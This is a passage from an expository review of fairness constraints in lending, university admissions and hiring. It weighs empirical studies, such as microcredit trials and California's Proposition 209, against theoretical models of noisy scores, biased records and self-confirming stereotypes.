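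The trial shows less about people far below the cut-off because it left out the 705 clearly bad risks, and the officers then chose which marginal applicants to approve. It also tested only one lender, in a market where the alternatives were poor.

### Results for other kinds of loan

Karlan and Zinman found less benefit in a similar trial with small business owners in Manila, reported in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010). They tested the usual argument for microcredit, that it raises profits, expands businesses and lets households consume more, and on average the results did not support it.

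A more recent trial tested loans that people take out on their phones. In *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) randomly approved loans for people in Nigeria whom the lender would otherwise have refused. Approval substantially improved people's ratings of their own well-being three months later, but offering a larger loan made no difference. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* reports a sample of 1,618 applicants. An earlier version of the paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) ruled out large short-term increases or decreases in income and spending.

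This trial is especially relevant to demographic parity because the lender approved people regardless of their credit scores, so the loans were not limited to applicants just below a cut-off. But three months is too short to show how a default affects someone over several years.

Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed the research on digital credit and found little evidence of consistent benefits to borrowers. Two evaluations found gains, one in resilience and one in subjective well-being, and none found statistically significant harm. They also report that customers often don't understand the terms of their loans, which weakens the argument that applicants must expect to benefit because they applied.

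Larger loans to businesses may help applicants more. *Credit, Income and Inequality* compares small-business owners just above a bank's cut-off score with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Approval raised the owners' incomes five years later by more than 10%, mostly because they invested the money. The effect was stronger for owners who had more trouble getting credit. All the applicants already had businesses to invest in, so the result may not apply to someone borrowing to pay a bill.

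*Does Formal Credit Lead to More Financial Inclusion or Distress?* (Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues, 2019) uses the same method at a bank in Paraguay. The bank lent to applicants whose predicted chance of default was at most 19.6%. This means a repayment chance of at least 80.4%, almost exactly the break-even point of 0.8 in the running example. Those who qualified had many more enquiries at the credit bureau afterwards, particularly from formal lenders, and the increase lasted. More enquiries can mean that lenders had become willing to consider these applicants or that the applicants needed more money, so this result alone doesn't show whether they were better off.

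*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports the American trial that comes closest to testing the assumption that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score. Researchers randomly encouraged some people to take out a credit-builder loan, which is meant to improve a borrower's credit record. On average, this changed neither their scores nor their chance of having a score. People with no other loans did better, and people who already had loans did worse. Applicants with the same chance of repaying can therefore have different break-even points, depending on their existing debts.

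### University admission and the mismatch hypothesis

In theory, admission to a selective university can also harm a student. According to the "mismatch" hypothesis, students who are less prepared than their classmates would do better at a less selective university, among students with similar qualifications. Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024), in *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education*, describe two possible harms. Students may give up demanding subjects such as science and engineering, which tend to lead to higher pay, or they may fail to graduate. But a selective university may also offer better teaching and job prospects.

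When California stopped using group-specific thresholds, it provided a test of whether they had helped marginal applicants. In the 1990s, the University of California, Berkeley, ranked applicants on an index of grades and test scores with a maximum of 8,000. In one example from its archives, the score that guaranteed admission was 6,500 for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants and 7,150 for most others. Proposition 209, which voters passed in 1996, ended such preferences at the state's public universities, starting with the 1998 intake.

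*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) linked the records of all first-year applicants to the University of California from 1994 to 2002 to national degree records and wages in California. It measured how outcomes changed for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants after Proposition 209 banned affirmative action at the state's public universities, and subtracted the change for white and Asian applicants with similar grades and test scores. If mismatch were the main effect of the old policy, the first group should have done better after the ban.

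These applicants did worse after the ban. They became 7.6 percentage points less likely to enrol at the three most selective campuses, and many moved to less selective universities. Among the quarter with the lowest index scores, the share who finished a bachelor's degree within six years fell by 4.3 points. Across all these applicants, the share with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics fell by 1.0 point, and the share with a graduate degree fell by 1.3 points. Their wages from age 24 to 34 were about 5% lower. Most applicants would have gone to the same university with or without the ban, so the losses for those who had to go elsewhere were probably much larger than these averages.

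The wage losses were concentrated among Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no clear fall in wages for Black applicants, although the ban affected their university places and degrees in similar ways. The sample of Black applicants was smaller, so he could have missed a modest effect.

Up to a fifth of the effect Bleemer measured could reflect gains by White and Asian applicants, who took some of the places, instead of losses by Black and Hispanic applicants. The ban also discouraged about 1,200 Black and Hispanic students a year from applying, which could have changed who was in the sample. But controlling for family income, parents' education and other characteristics hardly changed the results. The wage estimate is less secure, because the wages of Black and Hispanic applicants were already falling behind before the ban. When Bleemer ranked their wages against those of college-educated Californians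 of the same ethnicity, the earlier trend disappeared, and the remaining fall was about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year.

*Affirmative action and university fit* had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same ban. It found that graduation rates for minority students at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and it attributed 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Bleemer replies that the students who enrolled after the ban were better prepared than the coarse data in that study showed. When he used exact grades and test scores, the rise disappeared. His explanation is more convincing because he followed applicants wherever they enrolled, including those who no longer got into any of the university's campuses.

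Bleemer also checked whether weaker students had been dropping science courses because of the campus they attended. Black and Hispanic students got lower grades in introductory science courses and were less likely to continue, but their earlier schooling explained most of the difference. Their grades and persistence did not change after the ban.

To estimate how much applicants were hurt by losing places under the old policy, Bleemer compared white and Asian applicants just above and just below Berkeley's guaranteed-admission score in 1996 and 1997. Those below it were less likely to get in, but they went to other universities and ended up with similar degrees and earnings. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some loss, but they suggest that moving a place from one group to the other helped the person who gained it more than it hurt the person who lost it.

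### Evidence from other admissions policies

Antman and colleagues studied bans on affirmative action in Texas, Washington and Florida as well as California. They used census surveys of people aged 25 to 51 and compared those young enough for a ban to affect their college applications with those who were too old. Hispanic women became 4 percentage points less likely to finish college, and their earnings fell by 8.1%. The bans may have raised Black men's earnings and employment, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts, but those estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Results also differed between states, and in Texas the estimated effect on Hispanic women's earnings was positive.

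These figures cover everyone born in each state, most of whom never apply to a selective university. A 4-point fall among all Hispanic women is about as large as the fall Bleemer found among applicants with the lowest index scores. Lost university places alone are unlikely to explain such a large change across a whole population. The study is better evidence that the effects differ by sex and ethnic group than it is of their exact size.

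Antman and colleagues also describe two studies of quotas abroad. A selective Brazilian university reserved 45% of the places in each subject for Black and low-income students. Those who only just got in went on to earn 14% more, but other students on the same courses lost a similar amount. In India, a policy for lower-caste applicants raised the incomes of those it admitted, but the upper-caste applicants they displaced lost more. An outcome curve for group A would show the gains in both countries but leave out the losses to others.

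### Where the applicant's break-even point lies

If accepting marginal applicants helps them on average, their break-even point must be below the institution's cut-off. This was true of the South African borrowers, the small-business owners and most of the students in California, which supports Liu and colleagues' assumption that institutions usually set a stricter standard than the applicant's own interest requires. The assumption looks weaker in Manila and for credit-builder loans, where the average applicant gained little or nothing. The old cut-off in those cases may already have been close to the applicants' break-even point, so lowering it might not have helped them.

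The gap between the two break-even points depends on how much the applicant can gain from success and lose from failure. Defaulting on a four-month loan of $127 is unlikely to ruin someone, while keeping a job is worth far more than the loan. A family that defaults on a mortgage can lose its home and savings, so results from small loans give little reason to lower a mortgage lender's cut-off. A higher interest rate also lowers the lender's break-even point by increasing its profit on repaid loans, but raises the borrower's by making the loan less worthwhile.

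Most of this research also describes people close to a cut-off, while some constraints admit people well below it. In case 1 of the worked example, equal opportunity adds people in group A with a 0.75 or 0.6 chance of repaying, while demographic parity also adds people with a 0.4 chance. The South African borrowers, 71.5% of whom repaid in full, are more like the people added under equal opportunity than those with a 0.4 chance. Their gains are a reason to doubt that modestly lowering the cut-off would hurt group A, even where the simulation predicts that credit scores would fall. They provide little evidence about the additional loans that cause the harm under demographic parity.

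## Whether the scores and the recorded outcomes can be trusted

The thresholds worked out so far depend on the bank knowing each applicant's chance of repaying. In practice the bank has only a score built from records of earlier borrowers. The score may be too low for group A as a whole, or less reliable for individuals in A than in B. The records may contain false outcomes, and they contain no outcomes for people the bank refused. A fairness constraint can offset some of these faults, but others make a constraint harder to apply.

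### Scores that are too low for group A

Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank underestimates group A's scores, it accepts fewer people from A under both a single threshold and demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the bank also underestimates the share of A's good borrowers who score above each cut-off.

In the made-up example from the first section, 20 of every 100 people in group A have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30 have a 0.7 chance and 50 have a 0.4 chance. Suppose the score wrongly puts 10 of the 20 best applicants in the middle band and 10 of the 30 middle applicants in the bottom band, so the bank counts 10, 30 and 60 people in the top, middle and bottom bands. Group A makes up 30% of applicants. As before, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150.

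| Policy | A's selection rate, accurate scores | A's selection rate, scores too low | A's average change, accurate scores | A's average change, scores too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 20% | 10% | +10.5 | +5.3 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 40% | +12.8 | +12.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 46% | 40% | +12.4 | +12.0 |

Demographic parity is about 2 points better for group A than the single threshold when the scores are accurate. When A's scores are too low, it is almost 7 points better, mostly because it selects the 10 strong applicants whom the single threshold now misses. The low scores also widen the range of selection rates at which A does better than under the single threshold, from 20–54% to 10–54%. If the errors lowered A's scores without changing the order of its applicants, the top of the range would also rise, to 62.5%.

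Liu and colleagues conclude that possible measurement error is a reason to favour the constraints. But if the bank can tell how large the error is, it would do better to raise group A's scores by the right amount and hold everyone to the same standard of risk.

American credit scores don't seem to have this fault, at least judged by recorded repayment. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. By this test the scores overstate Black borrowers' chances of repaying, and more accurate scores would widen the racial gap.

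But among people who had no such delinquency in the next four years, Black people's scores were 71 points lower on average. This gap is weak evidence that the score is wrong, because unequal base rates produce such a gap even when a score is perfectly calibrated. A defender of equal opportunity will still see it as the more important figure, because it describes what happens to people who pay their debts.

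### Scores that are noisier for group A

A score can be right on average and still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose the true creditworthiness of a group's members varies around an average μ with variance V, and the score adds random error with variance N. If both follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate for an applicant is

μ + V/(V + N) × (score − μ).

The noisier the score, the closer the lender's estimate should be to the group's average. Suppose an applicant scores 700 and belongs to a group with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. If the error also has a standard deviation of 50, the lender should estimate 650. If the error's standard deviation is 110, it should estimate only 617. A lender with a cut-off of 640 would accept the applicant in the first case and refuse them in the second, even though it used the information correctly both times.

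Noise makes both good and weak applicants look more like the rest of their group. This hurts good applicants when the cut-off is above the group's average and helps weak applicants when it is below.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgage applicants using credit records for 50 million people. For applicants who didn't get a mortgage, they checked whether the person fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years. They measured the credit score's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. Accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

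A better algorithm would not have closed the gap in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 variables and found that training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, barely changed the gap. The area under the curve was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts in their credit files and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the files, including past defaults and the lack of a mortgage, explained about half of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect less stable incomes, which would make default harder to predict from any credit file.

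The estimated effect on lending comes from a model in which lenders combine the credit score with other information. In the model, the error in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Giving both groups equally precise scores would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would approve. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify some applicants as bad risks. These figures depend on the model's assumptions of bell-curve distributions and perfect competition, so they are less certain than the gap in the scores' accuracy.

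The lenders seem to have applied much the same standard to everyone. Blattner and Nelson used periods when regulatory examinations led banks to lend more freely, and estimated that 6.9% of marginal minority borrowers and 6.3% of other marginal borrowers defaulted. A single standard of risk can therefore leave many good applicants in group A without loans because the lender knows less about them.

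Noise may also explain part of what Bakker and colleagues found. A scoring formula that ignores group membership doesn't adjust a high score in group A towards A's lower average, so high scorers in A default more often than their scores imply. Blattner and Nelson produced a similar pattern in simulations with noise alone. Someone who sees only the higher default rate might conclude that scores are too high for group A, and miss the good borrowers the formula fails to identify.

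Demographic parity is a poor remedy for noise, because a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carelessly. In *The Arity of Disparity*, Caro and Nelson (2024) imagine a lender that tosses a weighted coin for applicants with no credit history. Equal opportunity would at least reveal the problem.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, use the term "differential validity" for predictions that are less accurate for some groups. They argue that regulators should weigh it alongside the gap in approval rates, because reducing one can increase the other. If noise has been helping weak applicants in group A get approved, for example, better data will reduce A's approval rate.

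### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Biased records are a stronger argument for a constraint, because a bank may be unable to detect the error in its own data. Suppose groups A and B both have the scores that A has in the made-up example, but a fifth of A's successful borrowers are wrongly recorded as defaulters, whatever their score. A's top scorers repay 90% of the time, but their recorded rate is 72%, below the bank's break-even point of 80%. An unconstrained bank therefore refuses everyone in A and gives up an expected profit of 10 for every 100 people in the group.

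Equal opportunity can correct this mistake. The errors remove the same fraction of good borrowers at every score, so the share of good borrowers who have the top score stays at 31% (18 out of 59 in reality, 14.4 out of 47.2 in the records). The bank can now refuse A's top scorers only if it also refuses B's. As long as A makes up less than about 56% of applicants, the bank prefers to accept both, as it would have done with accurate records.

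Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general result of this kind for a learner that counts both types of error equally. They assume that the best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about a fraction η of each, with its errors spread evenly. This means that the groups have equal base rates. The data for group B are accurate. For group A, only a fraction k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures reach the data, and a fraction ν of those successes carry the wrong label. A learner that imposes equal opportunity on these faulty data finds the best true rule if

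g(B)(1 − 2η) + g(A)[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)k₊ − ηk₋] > 0

and

g(B)(1 − 2η) + g(A)[(1 − η)k₋ − η(1 − 2ν)k₊] > 0.

If the first condition fails, the learner does better on the faulty data by refusing everyone, and if the second fails, by accepting everyone. Both conditions hold whenever group A is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people. This is true however bad A's records are, as long as some successes and failures remain. The constraint works when both conditions hold because group B's accurate data outweigh A's faulty data.

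Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting, and extend the result to cases where the best rule is wrong more often about some people than about others.

Equalised odds is less reliable. It can recover the best rule if successes are missing from A's data, but not if they are mislabelled, because good borrowers recorded as defaulters then count as false positives when they are accepted. In the lending example, top scorers make up 11% of the recorded defaulters in A and 5% in B, so accepting the top scorers in both groups appears to violate equalised odds. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied a lending model with one score in which the records mislabelled some good borrowers in the disadvantaged group. Policies chosen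 to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on those records still satisfied them on accurate data, but policies chosen to satisfy equalised odds did not.

Blum and Stangl found that demographic parity fails when successes are missing from group A's data. The best rule then accepts a smaller share of the people in group A's data than in group B's, so it seems to break parity. A bank can avoid this problem by comparing selection rates among all its applicants, which it can do without knowing who repaid.

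These results depend heavily on equal base rates. If a smaller share of group A would really repay, the most profitable policy usually violates equal opportunity, so imposing the constraint moves the bank away from that policy. Blum and Stangl suggest that equal base rates are realistic for some crimes, which groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest one group far more often. The assumption is much less plausible for American credit.

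The errors must also be unrelated to the score. If all of A's mislabelled borrowers had low or middling scores, 38% of A's recorded good borrowers would be in the top band instead of 31%. The bank would then think A's good borrowers had a better chance of a loan than B's, and might have to lend less to A to satisfy equal opportunity.

An institution could instead give more weight to A's recorded successes until the two groups' success rates match. Blum and Stangl show that this works if successes are either missing or mislabelled, but can fail if both problems occur together. The method also assumes equal base rates, and choosing the right correction requires knowing how the errors arose.

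### Outcomes that the bank never sees

Even accurate records don't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. Among those it accepted, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, because everyone who repaid got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that an algorithm trained on such data to close the gap in true positive rates will find none, however many good borrowers the bank refuses. The missing outcomes can also hide errors in the scores. If the bank refuses good borrowers in group A because their scores are too low, it never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake.

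The paper's first step is to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved and combine the predictions with the known outcomes. The estimate for each group is then

true TPR × (1 − R × e / b),

where R is the share of the group that the bank refuses, e is the amount by which it overestimates the refused applicants' average chance of success, and b is its estimate of the group's base rate. In the made-up example, the bank refuses 80% of group A. If it underestimates their chances by 10 percentage points, it calculates a true positive rate of 35% when the real figure is 31%.

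The bank estimates how large its prediction error might be by checking its predictions for people it accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This works only if the bank has sometimes accepted such people, which a strict cut-off prevents because nobody below it gets a loan. Under the proposed algorithm, the bank therefore accepts some applicants it is unsure about, particularly where it knows little about the people it refuses.

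In a lending simulation based on the 2003 credit data, algorithms given only accepted applicants' outcomes left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points in true positive rates. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, about as well as an algorithm given everyone's outcomes. Its total reward was 1,246, including the bank's starting balance of 1,000, compared with about 1,625 for an algorithm that only maximised reward. A version that never accepted people it rated as very poor prospects scored 1,326 and kept the gap to 5 points. These results suggest that a bank could learn enough without lending to everyone. However, a simulated population is much simpler than a real one, and some of the people who receive loans as part of this learning will default.

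### Fix the score or constrain the decision?

Defenders of a single threshold advise institutions to improve a flawed score rather than constrain the decisions based on it. Blattner and Nelson's results support this view, since more precise scores would help both creditworthy minority applicants and lenders. They also show that the advice is hard to follow, because even a lender that can change its algorithm in a few weeks can't give applicants the years of credit history they lack.

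Defenders of constraints reply that the institution may not know that anything is wrong. The usual check on a score compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes, so in the example with mislabelled borrowers, a score that gives A's top scorers a 72% chance of repaying passes. Liao and Naghizadeh add that an unconstrained bank has little reason to look for such errors if group A is small, because they don't affect its decisions about group B. Under a constraint, errors in A's data also lead to worse decisions about B, so the bank has more to gain from correcting them.

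This reply is persuasive when there is independent evidence that the groups are alike, as there may be for arrests. Without such evidence, a hidden error could be in either direction, so a bank can't tell from the possibility of one which way to move its cut-offs. Better data also wouldn't settle whether a lender should compensate for past injustice.

Lenders would resolve much of the factual disagreement if they approved some applicants at random at every score, as the trials with marginal borrowers did near the cut-off. If people in group A repaid more often than those in B with the same score, the score would be too low for A, and defenders of a single threshold should accept a lower cut-off for A. If repayment rose less steeply with the score in A than in B, the score would probably be noisier for A, and the lender should look for better information.

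A lender can afford such a test near the cut-off. It would need about 1,250 random approvals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repayment rates of 70% and 75%. In the running example, each loan to someone in the middle band costs the bank only as much as it earns on one of its best borrowers. Losses are much larger further down the scale, and more borrowers default.

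Caro and Nelson suggest that regulators could run an approval lottery as part of their fair-lending examinations. They also suggest using refused applicants' records on other loans, or their repayments to competing lenders. Both kinds of records are cheaper to use than a lottery, but they leave out people nobody will lend to, and another lender's terms may affect who repays.

Random approvals can't reveal false records if the same people or systems record the new outcomes. An auditor could compare credit-bureau files with lenders' own payment ledgers. An employer could ask assessors who don't know a worker's group to judge the same work again. If the new assessments showed equal success rates across groups and the old ones did not, the employer would have good reason to use equal opportunity until it could replace the old records.

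## What happens when a policy is repeated and people respond to it

Liu and colleagues follow applicants through one round of loans and take each person's chance of repaying as given. But institutions usually keep a policy for years, and applicants learn what it rewards. A student may work less hard if a college place is almost certain or almost impossible to get, and someone who repays one loan may be more likely to repay the next. A constraint that helps or hurts group A in its first year can therefore have the opposite effect later.

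### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether a temporary rule of equal selection rates can produce lasting gains. In their model, employers give each worker either an ordinary job or a better one. An employer gains if the better job goes to a qualified worker and loses if it goes to an unqualified one. Workers become qualified by investing beforehand, for example by studying hard at school, and the cost of investing varies from person to person. Employers see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has invested. The distribution of costs and the accuracy of the test are the same in both groups.

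A worker invests if the better job is worth enough and investing makes it likely enough. A qualified worker gets the job with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and an unqualified worker with a probability equal to the false positive rate. If the job is worth w, the benefit of investing is therefore

w × (TPR − FPR).

This is small when employers accept almost nobody or almost everybody.

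Employers set a group's cut-off based on the share of its members they believe are qualified. If they believe few members of group A are qualified, they set a strict cut-off for it. Members of A then gain less from investing in qualifications, so fewer of them invest, and the employers' low expectation turns out to be correct.

Suppose the test gives a pass, a fail or an unclear result. Qualified workers pass 40% of the time and get an unclear result the other 60%. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result the other 20%. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of a group that invests equals TPR − FPR. Employers gain 1 from a qualified worker in that job and lose 4 from an unqualified one, so they break even when the probability that a worker is qualified is 0.8.

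| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe to be qualified | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is qualified | 67% | 92% |
| Results that employers accept | Pass | Pass or unclear |
| True positive rate | 40% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| Share that invests | 40% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 16% | 84% |

The groups differ only in what employers expect of them. One employer can't end the pattern by being more generous to group A, because workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury show that employers also lose from the stereotype. In this example, employers earn 16 from every 100 workers in A and 64 from every 100 in B.

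### When equal selection rates leave the stereotype in place

A rule requiring equal selection rates can permanently end the stereotype about group A. If the rule leads both groups to invest equally, employers come to expect the same of both and use the same cut-off, so the government can withdraw the rule. But employers can also comply while still expecting little of group A.

Suppose A makes up 10% of workers. Employers lose least by complying if they keep accepting 84% of B and raise A's selection rate to 84%. Only 52% of A pass or get an unclear result, so employers also have to accept two-thirds of those who fail. An unqualified worker in A now gets the better job 73% of the time, and only 27% of the group still finds it worth investing. Employers then have to accept even more people who fail. The share that invests drops to 22% in the next round and settles at 20%, half its level before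 the rule.

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers still believe that group A is less qualified, and they are still right.

The outcome in this example depends on the size of group A. When A makes up more than about 13% of workers, employers lose less by accepting fewer people from B than by accepting people from A who fail. If A makes up 20%, employers start by accepting 52% of each group, which includes everyone in A who passes or gets an unclear result. The share of A that invests then rises to 80%. B's share falls to 55% because employers now turn down most of B's unclear results, but after several rounds both groups settle at 80%.

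The patronising equilibrium can exist because two levels of investment lead to the same selection rate. If every qualified worker gets the job and an unqualified one gets it with probability y, the share that invests is 1 − y and the selection rate is

1 − y + y².

This is 84% both when y is 0.2 and when y is 0.8. Coate and Loury prove that equal selection rates always end the stereotype if a stricter cut-off always reduces the share accepted, even after accounting for its effect on investment. As a rough guide, they suggest that the condition holds when the test reveals little about who has invested, or when the average worker would not find investing worthwhile even with the strongest possible incentive.

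Even when employers end up with equal beliefs, the rule may have lowered their opinion of B instead of raising their opinion of A. If group A does face higher costs, the rule can also widen the gap in performance. Coate and Loury therefore think it more reliable to reward workers directly for getting better jobs, which raises w without lowering the standard. In the example, a temporary bonus worth half the value of the job would raise the share of A that invests to 60%. Employers would then start accepting A's unclear results, and 80% of A would keep investing after the bonus ended.

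Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the model in a laboratory game. The researchers easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears. Where the theory predicted a patronising equilibrium, participants invested more than expected, which the researchers attribute to the appeal of a guaranteed outcome. A laboratory game is a poor substitute for a labour market, but the result suggests that lower standards may discourage people less than the theory predicts.

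### Equal error rates and equal incentives

Equalised odds gives both groups the same incentive to invest whenever the job is worth the same to both, because the benefit of investing is w × (TPR − FPR). *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), by Christopher Jung and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about crime. In its model, people decide whether to commit a crime by weighing what they would gain against their other opportunities and the risk of punishment. Opportunities and costs differ between groups. A court sees imperfect evidence of guilt and aims to minimise crime.

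Deterrence depends on how much committing a crime raises a person's chance of punishment. That increase depends on how much evidence the court requires, not on how many other members of their group commit crimes. The best policy is therefore to require the same amount of evidence to punish anyone, which gives both groups the same false positive and false negative rates.

When groups have different crime rates, the same evidence implies different probabilities of guilt. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. If 10% of a group commits the crime, that evidence makes guilt 53% likely, but if 20% does, it makes guilt 71% likely. A court with one cut-off on the probability of guilt would therefore convict people in the second group on weaker evidence. Jung and colleagues point out that using group crime rates this way only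 distorts incentives. Innocent people in the high-crime group face a greater risk of conviction, so they gain less by obeying the law. This is an argument against a single threshold on estimated risk.

Equal opportunity would also avoid the patronising outcome in the hiring example. To match B's true positive rate of 100%, employers would have to accept A's unclear results, but they would have no reason to accept anyone who failed. The share of A that invests would rise to 80%. The rule would be hard to enforce because a regulator would need to know how many qualified workers the employers had turned down, and Coate and Loury assume that outsiders can see only who gets the better job. The rule also doesn't guarantee a good result. If employers believed that only 40% of each group was qualified, they would accept only those who passed, which would satisfy the rule and keep both groups at 40%.

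### Parity at the start of a career

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, are more optimistic about equal selection rates. In their model, workers start in a temporary labour market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire whomever they like based on past performance. Ability is the same in both groups, but acquiring skills costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation. A group's reputation depends on how many of its members have recently done well at work.

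Under parity, firms require less training from group A, which makes up for its members' higher training costs. Firms therefore hire equally able people from both groups. As more of A's members do well at work, the group's reputation improves and its training costs fall for the next generation, so the gap between the two training standards narrows. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to a single stable state in which they do equally well. By then, firms would hire equal shares of both groups even without the rule.

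They also prove that, if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, nobody is worse off in this state than under the unequal outcomes that a single standard or group stereotypes would produce. Without such strong demand, some people in B who would get a job under a single standard might lose it to someone in A.

No patronising equilibrium appears here because Hu and Chen assume that firms observe how much each worker has invested and hire nobody below the required level. Under a lower standard, workers can invest less and still get the job, but they can't get it without investing. In Coate and Loury's model, a worker can get the job without investing, and each reduction in the standard makes this more likely. College admissions may be closer to Hu and Chen's model when they depend on completed courses, and closer to Coate and Loury's when they depend on an interview.

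Convergence also depends on one generation's success lowering the next generation's costs. If group A's costs are high because its schools are poor, and successful members move away instead of improving those schools, parity in hiring may have to be permanent.

### Repeating a lending policy

Other models leave out deliberate effort and ask how a population changes as a bank repeats its policy. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, follow each group's average chance of repaying, μ. After each round it becomes

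β × (share accepted) × (their average chance) + ν × (share refused).

Here β is slightly below 1 to reflect the harm of defaults, and ν is the level people move towards when they are refused credit. Both values are the same for the two groups. The distribution of chances within each group keeps a similar shape from round to round.

A bank that considers only the current round uses one cut-off, and both groups end up at the same average. A bank that also considers later rounds may treat them differently. It will lend to a group at a loss if better repayment later makes up for the loss, and give up on a group that would take too long to improve. In one example, groups that start with an average of at least 0.76 rise to 0.976, while those that start lower end at 0.617.

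Williams and Kolter prove that demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off all prevent this split if interest rates are not too high. Under each rule, the weaker group never faces a higher cut-off than the stronger one. In the relevant range, a lower cut-off raises a group's long-run average, so the weaker group must eventually catch up. From then on, the bank treats the two groups identically.

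They also ran the model on the 2003 credit data. Without a constraint, white borrowers became much better off and Black borrowers did not. Equal opportunity improved both groups' averages, and a single cut-off lowered both. Demographic parity at first hurt the white group but later left both groups better off than at the start.

The update formula makes refusal extremely harmful. If ν is 0.2, as in the paper's examples, one refusal lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying from 0.7 to 0.2. The applicant's break-even chance of repaying is ν/β, or about 0.2, compared with 0.67 in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. Almost any extra loan therefore helps the group, so a constraint that increases lending will appear beneficial.

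The formula also conflicts with the description of loans as a way for people to advance. An accepted person's chance never rises, because it is multiplied by β. A group can improve only when the people refused have an average chance below ν, because refusal then raises their chance. A group with an average of 0.976 would therefore decline, so the figures in the example can't be right. The convergence proof is useful mainly for showing which assumptions lead to equality.

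One of those assumptions is that the bank predicts equally well for both groups. Williams and Kolter show that if its estimates are less reliable for one group, the averages never meet under any of the constraints, except by coincidence. This may be their most relevant result, since credit scores seem to be noisier for minority applicants.

### Following the share of people who are qualified

Zhang and colleagues (2020) modelled qualifications instead of scores. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, adopt the same basic assumption: a person's next qualification depends only on the current one and on whether the institution accepts them, and it does so in the same way in both groups. If people are either qualified or not, a group whose qualified share is α moves to

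α [TPR × a₁ + (1 − TPR) × a₀] + (1 − α) [FPR × b₁ + (1 − FPR) × b₀].

The chance of being qualified in the next round is a₁ for a qualified person who was accepted and a₀ for one who was refused. For unqualified people, the corresponding chances are b₁ and b₀.

Suppose the institution can tell exactly who is qualified. Without a constraint it accepts only those people, and each round multiplies the gap between the groups by a₁ − b₀. Under demographic parity, if group A is small, the institution also accepts enough unqualified people from A to match B's selection rate, and each round multiplies the gap by a₁ − b₁. Parity closes the gap faster only if b₁ is greater than b₀, that is, if unqualified people are more likely to become qualified after being accepted than after being refused.

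For example, suppose 70% of B and 50% of A are qualified at the start, qualified people who are accepted stay qualified, and a fifth of refused people become qualified each round. Without a constraint, the 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points after one round and 13 after two. If 30% of the unqualified people who are accepted become qualified each round because they learn on the job, parity reduces the gap to 14 points and then to 10. If none of them do, because they have no reason to, the gap stays at 20 points for as long as parity is required.

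Montaseri and Gohari study a fine that grows with the gap in selection rates. They too find cases where the fine stops groups from becoming equally qualified when they would have done so without it, and they give conditions that prevent this. Jabbari and Wang (2026) report in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* that Zhang and colleagues showed that repeating demographic parity or equal opportunity can keep groups from improving and widen the gap between them, while a policy with no constraint avoids that stagnation but doesn't always remove the gap.

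### Why lending just below break-even can pay

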